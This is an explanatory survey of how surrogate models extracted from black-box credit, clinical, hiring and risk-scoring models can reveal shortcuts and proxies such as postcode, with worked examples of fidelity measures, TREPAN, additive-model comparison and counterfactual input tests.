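# Extracted Decision Logic as Evidence of Shortcut Learning in Credit, Clinical and Hiring Models

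## Shortcuts, proxies and the kinds of evidence that reveal them

Lenders, hospitals and employers use predictive models to estimate, from facts about a person, the chance that an applicant will default on a loan, that a patient has pneumonia, or that a candidate will suit a job. Some of these models fit on one page and anyone can read them. Others are black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses this term both for functions too complicated for any human to understand and for functions that a company keeps secret.

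One way to study a black-box model is to build a simpler model that imitates it and examine the simpler model's rules, curves or weights, which are called the extracted decision logic. Sometimes this logic looks wrong. For example, a patient's predicted risk may fall where doctors would expect it to rise, or a loan score may depend heavily on postcode. An auditor then has to work out whether the odd pattern comes from the original model or only from the imitation and, if it comes from the original, whether it is a fault.

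The model whose behaviour is in question is the *audited model*. A *surrogate model* is a simpler, readable model that someone fits to the audited model's outputs. Its *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces those outputs, which is no guide to whether the outputs are right. A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails, or does harm, once the model is in use. A *proxy* is an input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for something else. Some invented examples:

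| | Loan | Hospital | Job application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | A neural network that scores applicants for risk of default | A neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays | A vendor's secret model that ranks résumés |
| Surrogate model | A short decision tree that gives nearly the same risk scores | A sum of a few readable terms that gives nearly the same probabilities | A points card that gives nearly the same ranking |
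| Shortcut | The branch code: one branch served a factory town in good years, and the factory has since closed | The type of X-ray machine: staff wheel the portable one to the sickest patients | The résumé template of one college from which the firm used to recruit |
| Proxy | Postcode, standing in for race | An order for a blood test, standing in for a doctor's existing suspicion | A gap in employment, standing in for motherhood |

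### Why training rewards shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *shortcut learning* for failures that researchers had described as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was watching his questioners' faces. In the paper's toy example, a small neural network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so either shape or position was enough to tell them apart. The network learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed.

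A bank or a hospital that trains a model leaves the same gap. From a large family of functions $f$ the developer picks one that keeps the average error on past cases low, a quantity that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write as

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

where $X$ stands for the inputs, $Y$ for what happened, $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong prediction and $P$ for the distribution that the past cases came from. No term in this formula concerns which inputs $f$ uses. The usual check afterwards, on cases that the developer set aside at random, draws on the same $P$, so a shortcut that worked in training works in the check too.

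In a made-up version of the X-ray machine example, a hospital has 200 X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The portable machine took 90 of the 100 X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 10 of the 100 others. The lung's appearance gives the right answer for 85% of patients with pneumonia and 85% of those without, and the two signals err independently. Many risk models add up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Use of the portable machine adds $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2, in favour of pneumonia, while a suspicious-looking lung adds $\ln(0.85/0.15)$, about 1.7, and a clear one subtracts the same amount. The model with the lowest error uses both signals and follows the machine signal whenever they disagree. It is right 90% of the time at this hospital, in both training and testing. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody, where 30 patients in 100 have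 pneumonia, the same model classifies all 100 as ill.

A model can learn a shortcut simply by doing what its developer asked. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists noise as one cause, since models tend to take the shortcut when the relevant inputs are noisier than the irrelevant ones. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common loss function for classification also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became easier to learn the more strongly it correlated with the true label. Collecting more data of the same kind does little to fix this. Better sampling would remove the misleading correlations that come from careless collection, but others exist in the world itself. Cows really do stand on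 grass, so even a perfect sample of cow photographs would have mostly green backgrounds.

A model does not necessarily use every shortcut available in its data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a set of all attributes that correlate misleadingly with the label and a subset that the trained classifier exploits. D'Amour and colleagues found that two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that use different shortcuts but have the same accuracy on held-out data.

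### Proxies that predict well

The lender in the table has its own reasons to remove the branch code, since its loans will start to go bad if it keeps using it. But postcode may continue to predict default in later years and in other cities, and the lender may still have no right to use it, or no decent reason to.

A model can still use proxies for race when race is left out of its inputs. If default rates differ between two groups, scores that track default will differ between them too. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) makes the general point that any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce an association between the target and a protected characteristic. Improving accuracy therefore won't remove such a proxy, and neither will testing the model at another site, which is the obvious way to catch a shortcut. Detecting the proxy requires information about race.

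Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes two meanings of the claim that postcode is a proxy for race. One is that someone could guess race from postcode, which Tschantz calls the *capacity* of a proxy. The other is that the model's score depends on postcode, which is proxy *use*. Capacity comes in degrees and is very common, and a combination of inputs can have it even when each input seems unrelated to race. An auditor who looked only for capacity could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any input, so a charge of discrimination generally also needs evidence of use.

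Some inputs are both shortcuts and proxies. An order for a blood test predicts illness very well in old records because doctors placed it when they were already worried about the patient. If the hospital wants a warning before anyone is worried, the test will not yet have been ordered when the model has to make its prediction. Some unfairness in hiring and lending also comes from shortcut learning, but Geirhos and colleagues say that not all of it does.

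In American lending, the law on *disparate impact* is in dispute. The term means that a rule or model looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects test" from the regulation and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The new official wording, quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, forbids neutral criteria only where they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disfavouring people by protected characteristics. The Center is itself involved in the dispute, because it represents two organisations that sued over the rule on 29 October 2026,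 as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Fourteen state attorneys general maintain in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that unjustified disparate impact is still unlawful and that a federal agency cannot rewrite the statutes. The dispute matters to auditors because querying a model can establish that its scores depend on postcode, but not what its developers intended.

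### Five kinds of evidence

People have exposed shortcuts and proxies in quite different ways, and the letters below serve as labels for them:

- (a) a surrogate fitted to the audited model's outputs
- (b) a readable model trained on the same data as the audited model, to predict the real outcomes
- (c) tests that change one input and watch the score
- (d) reading the inputs, the weights or the documents
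- (e) comparing scores with outcomes across groups

Only a surrogate (a) is extraction in the strict sense. Many of the famous cases cited as successes of extraction rely on one of the other four kinds of evidence, so each case needs checking before it counts as support for extraction.

To fit a surrogate, an auditor needs inputs paired with scores. With *query access*, the auditor can choose inputs, send them to the model and see its outputs, but not its weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had a language model write surrogates this way. An auditor can also use a table of past scores, as Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did in *Distill-and-Compare*. They fitted a surrogate to the scores and a second model, the *outcome model*, to what actually happened. Both were additive models, which sum one readable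 curve per input and sometimes terms for pairs of inputs. An auditor can therefore subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the surrogate's to see at which ages the score is higher than the outcomes warrant.

A surrogate is evidence about the audited model itself, and it can reveal oddities that nobody thought to test for. But two models can produce the same outputs by different rules. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a surrogate could match the model's predictions fairly well using a rule about race, an input the model never had. Rudin would call such surrogates summaries of predictions rather than explanations, and would prefer that people use interpretable models from the start. A gap between the two curves in Tan and colleagues' method is also ambiguous. It may come from a region with little data, for example,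 or from an input that the audited model had and the auditor lacks.

The errors can also favour the company. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that searches for rule lists that closely imitate an unfair model but look much fairer. The follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), reports surrogates with less than half the unfairness of the models they imitated. Their fidelity stayed above 92% on census income data, 96% on marketing data, 90% on credit default data and 81% on data about reoffending. High fidelity is therefore weak reassurance when the company under audit built the surrogate.

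A readable model trained on the same data (b) is easier to obtain, because it requires no access to the audited model. The well-known rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying came from such a model. It shows that the data contain a misleading pattern and that one learning method learned it. Inferring that the audited model learned it too is a guess, perhaps a very good one where the pattern is strong. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stress that the same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that equally good models often disagree about which inputs matter.

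Changing one input and watching the score (c) is the most direct evidence of use. If an auditor edits the postcode on an application, leaves everything else alone and the score moves, the model uses postcode. In the notation of causal inference the test estimates

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}=y \mid \mathrm{do}(P=p)] \quad\text{and not}\quad \Pr[\hat{Y}=y \mid P=p]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's output and $P$ the postcode. The right-hand quantity describes applicants who happen to live at $p$, and they also differ from other applicants in income, age and much else. The left-hand one, as Tschantz explains, cuts those ties. That is its strength, and also why a null result can mislead: a model that gets the same information from the branch code and the employer's name may hardly react to a new postcode. These tests also find only what somebody thought to change. And a developer who knows the test cases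 in advance can adjust the outputs on just those cases, a danger that Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out.

Reading (d) covers input lists, weights and documents, which provide very different evidence. A list of inputs can be strong evidence of a shortcut by itself if it includes the blood-test order, though it shows only what the model could use. Weights reveal more because they belong to the model in question, but they too make it easy to confuse what a model could use with what it does use. According to *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical imaging, researchers can often recover sensitive attributes from a model's internal representations; this does not show that the prediction depends on them. Documents are the best source on why a developer chose a target or an input, and the only one of these sources that reveals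 much about intention. Researchers disagree somewhat about how far auditors can do without all this material. Cen and Alur regard query access as the minimum, because its results certainly concern the deployed model, while Casper and colleagues argue that it leaves too much hidden. The positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Cen and Alur agree that queries alone are not enough in every context.

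Comparing scores with outcomes across groups (e) can show, for example, whether black and white applicants with the same score default equally often, or whether a model that did well at one hospital does well at another. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, and it measures harm where it occurs. But it doesn't identify the input responsible, and a system can pass simple statistical tests of this kind while its reasoning remains biased. The outcome data may also be unreliable. Past discrimination can shape an arrest record, as Tan and colleagues caution about their own data, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

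## Extracting a readable model and measuring how closely it follows the original

To fit a surrogate, an auditor chooses some inputs, runs them through the audited model and records the outputs. The auditor then picks a form that people can read, such as a tree or a sum of curves, and fits it to those outputs. To check the surrogate, the auditor compares the two models on inputs not used in the fitting. Choices at any of these steps can reveal or hide a shortcut.

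### Inputs and outputs

Past cases are the easiest inputs to get. They contain realistic combinations of age, income and employment, but few unusual examples. An auditor with query access can also make up as many inputs as the budget allows, but some may describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. A surrogate that uses up its few branches on such inputs describes the network in a region where it never operates.

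Scores give more information for fitting a surrogate than decisions do. The original model may refuse applicants with predicted default risks of 51% and 99%, and a surrogate fitted to those decisions gets the same label for both. Log-odds are often more useful than probabilities because they separate small risks more widely. Risks of 0.1% and 1% differ by only 0.9 percentage points, but their log-odds differ by 2.3.

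The auditor also has to hold back some inputs for the comparison. In their paper on *REASONX*, a tool for reasoning about decision trees, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) trained each audited model on 70% of the data, fitted the surrogate on 21%, and kept the last 9% to test the surrogate.

### TREPAN: a tree grown by queries

A decision tree sends each case through a series of questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data because each question divides the cases, leaving only a few examples for choosing the questions near the bottom. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, observed that a tree learned from a trained network can avoid this shortage, since the network can label any number of new cases. Their 1996 program, TREPAN, needs only the network's predictions for the cases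 it submits.

TREPAN starts with the network's training examples and replaces their labels with the network's own outputs. Before it chooses a question at a node, it generates extra cases until it has enough, at least 1,000 in the experiments. It draws each input separately from that input's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the node. If applicants reach a node only with an income below £20,000 and a missed payment, all the generated applicants there have both. Because it draws the inputs separately, it can generate impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years' experience.

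To pick the question, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's classes, as measured by the gain ratio, a standard criterion. It then tries to expand that condition into an *m-of-n* test, such as "at least two of these three: a missed payment, under a year in the job, no savings". It adds one condition at a time, either keeping the threshold $m$ or raising it by one, and keeps changes that improve the gain ratio. An ordinary tree would need several nodes to express the same test. Such tests suit networks because networks add up weighted evidence.

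Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN goes to the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the estimated fraction of those on which the tree already matches the network. The product is the share of all cases that the tree gets wrong at that node. A node with 10% of the cases and 70% fidelity has a value of 0.03. One with 2% of the cases and no fidelity at all has 0.02, so it waits. This raises overall fidelity quickly, but it puts small groups at the back of the queue, and Craven and Shavlik stopped every tree at 15 questions.

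A node can also become a leaf earlier. In the experiments, this happened once the estimated chance that at least 95% of its cases shared a class rose above 95%. A leaf can therefore contain a small minority of cases that the network classifies differently from the rest.

Craven and Shavlik tested the program on four data sets and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the true outcomes:

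| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were also small. On the protein-coding task they had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees, though some of those 10 were m-of-n tests with several conditions each.

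The promoter row is the most relevant to auditing. The tree was only three points less accurate than the network, yet they disagreed on 14.3% of cases. Since there are two classes, the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of all cases. Such a tree may be a good classifier, but anyone who reads it to find out why the network makes mistakes will miss many of them.

Lending was an early application. *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003) applied TREPAN and two other extraction methods, Neurorule and Nefclass, to networks trained on the public German credit data and two sets of loan records from lenders in the Benelux countries. The best rule sets were short and classified applicants about as accurately as the networks. The researchers also rearranged rules into decision tables, where a credit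 manager could look up an applicant's case. Their evidence came from past applications rather than a lender's daily use of the tables.

### Additive models: a sum of curves

A tree gives a reader rules. An additive model gives one curve per input, and its general form is

$$g(y) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_k(x_k) + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $k$ is the number of inputs, $y$ the output, $h_0$ a baseline, $h_i$ the curve for input $x_i$, and $h_{ij}$ an optional term for a pair of inputs. When $y$ is a probability, $g$ converts it to log-odds. Suppose the baseline for a loan is −2.0, the applicant's age adds 0.3, income subtracts 0.5 and postcode adds 0.9. The total is −1.3, a default risk of about 21%. Without the postcode term, the total would be −2.2, or about 10%, so this address roughly doubles the predicted risk, and a reader can see its effect on the postcode curve.

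Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted such models to neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. They chose the curves that minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(F(x^t) - \hat{F}(x^t)\right)^2$$

where $F$ is the network's output (in log-odds for classification), $\hat{F}$ is the surrogate's, and $T$ is the number of cases. One version builds each curve from small trees: the program goes round the inputs in turn, each time adding a small correction to one curve, and averages over many trees to reduce noise. The other version uses splines, which are smooth curves joined from short pieces. The two did about equally well.

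Most of the surrogates had no terms for pairs of inputs, which keeps them readable but blurs some patterns. If a network penalises a postcode only when the applicant is under 25, a surrogate without pair terms has to spread that penalty over two curves, one for age and one for postcode. All young applicants then look slightly riskier, and so does everybody at that postcode. The part of the pattern that the curves can't fit remains as error. A term for age and postcode together would recover the pattern, but the reader would then have to study a surface instead of a curve, and a model with 20 inputs has 190 possible pairs.

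Tan and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate could recover a known pattern. They grouped blood oxygen and breathing rate values from pneumonia records into a few bins and trained a network on the result, so its output could change only at the bin edges. The surrogate received the original, unbinned values, yet its curves showed steps at those edges. This is good evidence that the curves follow the network, at least for patterns this coarse.

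On the pneumonia data, the additive surrogates' typical error was 0.35 in log-odds, enough to turn a predicted risk of 10% into nearly 14%. Three other ways of summarising the same network had errors of 0.43 to 0.47. The gap was much wider on a lending company's risk scores, where the surrogates' error was about 1.7 points and the other methods' errors were 3.9 to 5.9. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, there was almost no difference. One of the other methods, an adaptation of Shapley values (a way of dividing a prediction among the inputs), ranked the pneumonia patients by their true outcomes very slightly better than the surrogates did, despite following the network less closely. A developer who wants to replace the network might reasonably choose that method, but it is the wrong choice for an auditor, who needs to know how the network itself behaves.

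Another advantage of additive models is that researchers can subtract one model's curves from another's, as Tan and colleagues did in *Distill-and-Compare*. There is no obvious way to do this with decision trees.

### What 97% fidelity can hide

Let $f$ be the audited model, $s$ the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the fresh inputs. When the outputs are decisions, the usual measure of fidelity is the *agreement rate*:

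$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

This is the fraction of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. When the outputs are scores, there are several options. The *mean error*, $\frac{1}{n}\sum (s(x_i) - f(x_i))$, shows whether the surrogate runs too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel. The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so nothing cancels and large misses count for more. *R-squared* compares the squared errors with the spread of the audited model's scores around their mean $\bar{f}$:

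$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f(x_i) - s(x_i))^2}{\sum (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that gives everyone the average score. *Fidelity within a subgroup* is any of these measures computed only over the members of one group.

Here is an invented case. A network scores 10,000 loan applicants and refuses 2,000. It deducts points for ten postcodes, where 1,000 of the applicants live, and for 300 of them this deduction is the only reason for the refusal. An auditor who has no postcodes in the data fits a short tree. Suppose the tree is as good as it could possibly be and reproduces every other decision:

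| Group | Applicants | Network refuses | Tree refuses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 97% |
| Everyone the network refuses | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% |
| Residents of the ten postcodes | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 70% |
| Refused only because of postcode | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0% |

The auditor could accurately report that the tree has 97% fidelity and does not use postcode, yet the tree would mispredict the original model's decision for everyone the deduction harmed.

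If a group makes up a share $p$ of the inputs and the extracted model's overall agreement with the original is $A$, agreement within the group can be as low as $1 - (1-A)/p$, or zero where that is negative. When overall agreement is 97%, agreement must be at least 94% within a group that makes up half the applicants, but it can be as low as 70% within a group that makes up a tenth of them, and zero within a group that makes up 3%.

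Base rates also inflate the agreement rate. A tree that approved everybody would agree with this network 80% of the time. R-squared is less easily inflated. With refusal counted as 1 and approval as 0, the auditor's tree has an R-squared of 0.81, while the approve-everybody tree has one of −0.25.

An auditor would not know in advance who the 300 are, but can easily inspect the cases where the tree and the network disagree. In this example, the network refuses and the tree approves in every such case, and all of them come from ten postcodes. An auditor who can obtain addresses, even after fitting the tree, will find the pattern by sorting the disagreements by postcode. Checking the leaves helps less here. State and colleagues attach a fidelity figure to every leaf of a surrogate tree, which usefully separates the rules that match the audited model closely from those that match it loosely.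 But the tree's splits define its leaves, and a tree fitted without postcodes cannot split on them.

### Shorter surrogates follow less closely

A surrogate has to be short to be readable, but shortening it lowers its fidelity to the original model. State and colleagues fitted trees to an XGBoost model, which adds up the predictions of many small trees, using American census data about income. Trees three, four and five questions deep agreed with the model on 92.1%, 94.0% and 94.8% of cases. Each extra level can double the number of rules, so going from three levels to five raises the maximum from 8 rules to 32, while agreement rises by only 2.7 percentage points.

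How closely a short surrogate tree follows the original model depends heavily on the data. With three questions, agreement ranged from 76.7% to 98.3% across four credit data sets. The highest figure came from *Give Me Some Credit*, where about 7% of borrowers are in the default class. If a model predicts default for 7% of borrowers, a surrogate that never predicts default agrees with it 93% of the time, so 98.3% is less impressive than it sounds. The lowest figure came from a German data set of only 1,000 loans, which left about 210 for fitting the surrogate.

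*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It compares 12 surrogate and rule-extraction methods, applied to random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, here 500. The tests used 11 simulations, in which the inputs that mattered were known, and 67 public data sets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with classes. SLIM came closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. It grows a tree and puts a small additive model in each leaf, combining the two forms described above. For classes, the best method on average was inTrees, which extracts rules from the forest and prunes them into an ordered list.

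The surrogates varied greatly in size, even though the researchers tried to hold most of the methods to similar limits. In the simulations with numerical outcomes, ART was the most compact, with three or four decisions, and several other methods stayed below ten. MRT, which selects the most typical tree in the forest and leaves it unpruned, reached 671. For some methods, these counts understate how much a reader would have to study. SLIM's count, for example, includes its splits but not the coefficients in its leaves.

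The rankings are somewhat uncertain because Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly used default settings, and one method produced results on only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets. The version of SLIM they tested ran only on numerical outcomes, so an auditor who had approvals and refusals but no scores could not have used it. Still, no method was best on every measure, and that would probably remain true with better tuning.

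### Matching outputs with different inputs

Because Mairhöfer and colleagues had access to the forests, they could also check whether a surrogate used the same inputs as the forest, which fidelity does not measure. Surrogates that did well on one measure often did poorly on the other. In simulations with simple linear effects, a plain linear model was among the closest to the forest's predictions but resembled it poorly in the inputs it used. In a simulation where the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two conditions held, the rule-based method RuleFit matched the predictions best but also had low similarity in its inputs. MRT generally matched the forest's use of inputs well but its numerical predictions badly.

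Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may not show how the audited model reaches its decisions. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) require a surrogate to match the model on every recorded case, and its maintainers to revise it whenever a new case breaks the match. They built one for a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into age classes. It covered all 4,177 recorded cases with 20 rules, after 187 of those cases had prompted revisions. Yet they accept that several surrogates can have perfect fidelity while using different logic, and that matching every recorded case does not guarantee a match on the next one.

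To remedy this, they also estimated which inputs had mattered to the network in each case, and required the rules to fit those estimates as well as the outputs. They made the estimates with LIME, a method that perturbs a case and measures how the output changes. The added requirement narrows the choice of surrogates, but it also means the 20 rules can't be applied on their own. Finding the rule for a new case requires a new LIME estimate, and each estimate took 5,000 perturbed copies of the case.

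In the postcode example, suppose that everyone from the ten postcodes applied through one branch of the bank, and nobody else did. A tree that splits on branch code could then match the network on all 10,000 applicants just as well as a tree that splits on postcode, and the auditor might blame the wrong input. The auditor can't tell from those 10,000 records which input the network uses, but could find out by testing it on an applicant from one of the postcodes who applied at a different branch. If no such applicant exists, the auditor can invent one. TREPAN draws each input separately, so along with teenagers who have long careers, it also generates the applicants needed for this test.

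## Telling a shortcut from a sound predictor

Suppose the auditor of the lender's network obtains the applicants' postcodes, and a new surrogate tree contains the rule "refuse applicants from these ten postcodes". The rule looks bad, but so far it is only a rule in the tree. The network may indeed use postcode. It may instead use something that goes with postcode, such as the branch code, or something missing from the auditor's data, such as the value of the applicant's home, for which postcode is the best available substitute. The rule may also be an accident of the sample. Each explanation has its own test:

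| Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses postcode | Change the postcode alone and resubmit the case | The score moves |
| It uses a correlated input | Change the correlated input alone, then both together | The score follows the correlated input and ignores postcode |
| It uses an input that the data lack | Fit a far more flexible surrogate, and compare its errors with those of an outcome model | The flexible surrogate does no better, and both models err on the same people |
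| The rule is noise | Refit the surrogate on many random samples | The rule comes and goes |

Resubmitting cases requires query access, which many auditors don't have. Tan and colleagues designed *Distill-and-Compare* for an auditor who has only a table of past cases that lists each person's score, the actual outcome and at least some of the inputs.

### Subtracting the curves

The surrogate and the outcome model are both additive and use the same people and the same inputs. For each input $x_i$ the auditor calculates

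$$d_i(x_i) = h_i^{\text{score}}(x_i) - h_i^{\text{outcome}}(x_i)$$

If the surrogate's postcode curve is at 0.9 for some district and the outcome model's is at 0.2, the score adds 0.7 more to residents' log-odds of default than their repayment record warrants, which doubles their predicted odds. Because the two models have the same form and are fitted to the same sample, a gap between their curves is less likely to come from the choice of form or sample.

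The scores first have to be on the same scale as the outcomes. In the Chicago police data, for example, actual risk hardly rose with the score below 350 points, then rose steeply above that. Tan and colleagues therefore learned a curve that converts such scores to log-odds. This step assumes that the original score was well calibrated, so it can hide the fact that a model overstates everyone's risk, but differences between kinds of people remain visible.

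To deal with noise, they refitted both models on many random splits of the data and put a 95% interval on each difference:

$$\bar{d}_i \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h_i^{\text{score}}) + \mathrm{Var}(h_i^{\text{outcome}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_i^{\text{score}}, h_i^{\text{outcome}})}$$

An unusual sample tends to shift both curves in the same direction, and the covariance term accounts for this shared error, which cancels when one curve is subtracted from the other. The variance estimate tends to be too high, so the intervals are somewhat too wide. But each interval covers only one point, such as age 50, so a reader who searches a whole curve for gaps will sometimes find one by chance.

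Tan and colleagues checked the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One estimates the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, adding three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The data covered 126,457 stops, each described by 40 inputs. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero. This was an easy test, since an additive surrogate can express such a score exactly, and a plain linear model did just as well.

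The other check used the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 inputs, and the police said the model used eight of them. The surrogate's curves had clear shapes for those eight and were flat for the others, which included race and sex. The unused inputs were predictive in the outcome model, so the surrogate had followed the score and not simply learned who gets involved in shootings. This is better evidence for the method, but the data seem to have contained everything important that the model used, so the surrogate did not have to substitute other inputs for missing ones.

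### COMPAS and the missing inputs

COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, was a harder case because outsiders did not know which inputs it used. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the data from Broward County, Florida. The surrogate and the outcome model agreed about prior offences but disagreed about race. The surrogate assigned black people more risk, and white people less, than the outcomes warranted. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to men, and it treated people aged 18 and 19 as low risk, although the outcome model placed them among those at highest risk.

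Tan and colleagues offered several explanations and did not choose between them. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20, and only 19% were women, so the curves for those groups are based on little data. COMPAS might also be too simple to capture how youth interacts with sex or the seriousness of the charge, or it might use inputs that ProPublica never received.

The surrogate's fit supports the last of these. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. A random forest, which can express far more complicated patterns, did no better, so the additive form did not cause the error. Sample size had little effect. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the sample to 1,000 raised it only to 2.1.

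An auditor can also test formally for missing inputs. Suppose COMPAS uses employment history, which helps to predict reoffending, but the auditor's data lack it. The surrogate will then predict scores that are too low for some people, and the outcome model will underestimate the risk of reoffending for many of the same people, so the sizes of the two models' errors will correlate. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. It was 0.00 to 0.01 for each of the two police scores, and 0.00 to 0.03 for the lending company Lending Club. A correlation of 0.1 is small, but together with the poor fit it makes missing inputs the most likely explanation. The race curve is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS uses race, because the surrogate may have used race as a proxy for the missing inputs.

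The test can miss shortcuts because it detects a missing input only if the audited model uses it and it also predicts the outcome in the auditor's data. For example, the branch code from the factory town stops predicting default once the factory closes. If the audited model still uses the code but the auditor's data lack it, the surrogate will make errors on that branch's customers and the outcome model won't. The correlation will stay near zero, and the test will miss the shortcut.

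Lending Club's scores were easier to imitate, with a typical error of about 2.5 on a scale of 2 to 36. The audit covered loans from 2007 to 2011. Its main finding was that, in the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. The surrogate showed the same pattern much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggested that Lending Club might have been slow to update its model as conditions changed. They did not report a discriminatory proxy, and the finding is closer to the opposite of a shortcut, because the score gave too little weight to a real risk.

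### Holding income fixed and changing the postcode

An auditor with query access can test for a shortcut more directly. The lender's network refuses half of the 1,000 applicants from the ten postcodes and about 17% of everyone else. Some of that gap may come from lower incomes, so the auditor resubmits the 1,000 applications with postcodes outside the ten, keeping income and every other input the same. Refusals fall from 500 to 200. The postcode therefore accounts for 30 points of the 33-point gap, and income and the other inputs account for about 3.

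All these residents applied through one branch, however, and the result would look different if the network penalised the branch. The number of refusals depends on what triggers the deduction:

| Change | Postcode triggers it | Branch triggers it | Either is enough | It takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| New postcode | 200 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| New branch | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
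| New postcode and branch | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If either of two correlated inputs is enough to produce a model's decision, an auditor who changes one at a time will see no effect and conclude that the model relies on neither. Auditors therefore need to change correlated inputs together as well as separately.

Holding income fixed is a choice. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* describes a hiring model that gives great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject, so changing the subject on an application barely changes the score. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so an applicant who had studied it would have had more experience and a better score. Some researchers would count that as discrimination by subject. A narrower test, of how the model uses one input, should hold the others fixed.

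### Applicants who could not exist

Many importance measures automate this test by shuffling one input's values among all the cases and recording how much the predictions worsen. This can mislead when inputs are correlated. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) demonstrates the problem with a random forest and two inputs that rise and fall together, only one of which affects the outcome. The real cases lie along a diagonal on a plot of the two inputs, but shuffling scatters them over the whole square. The forest extrapolates in the corners, where there were no real cases, and those predictions make the irrelevant input look important.

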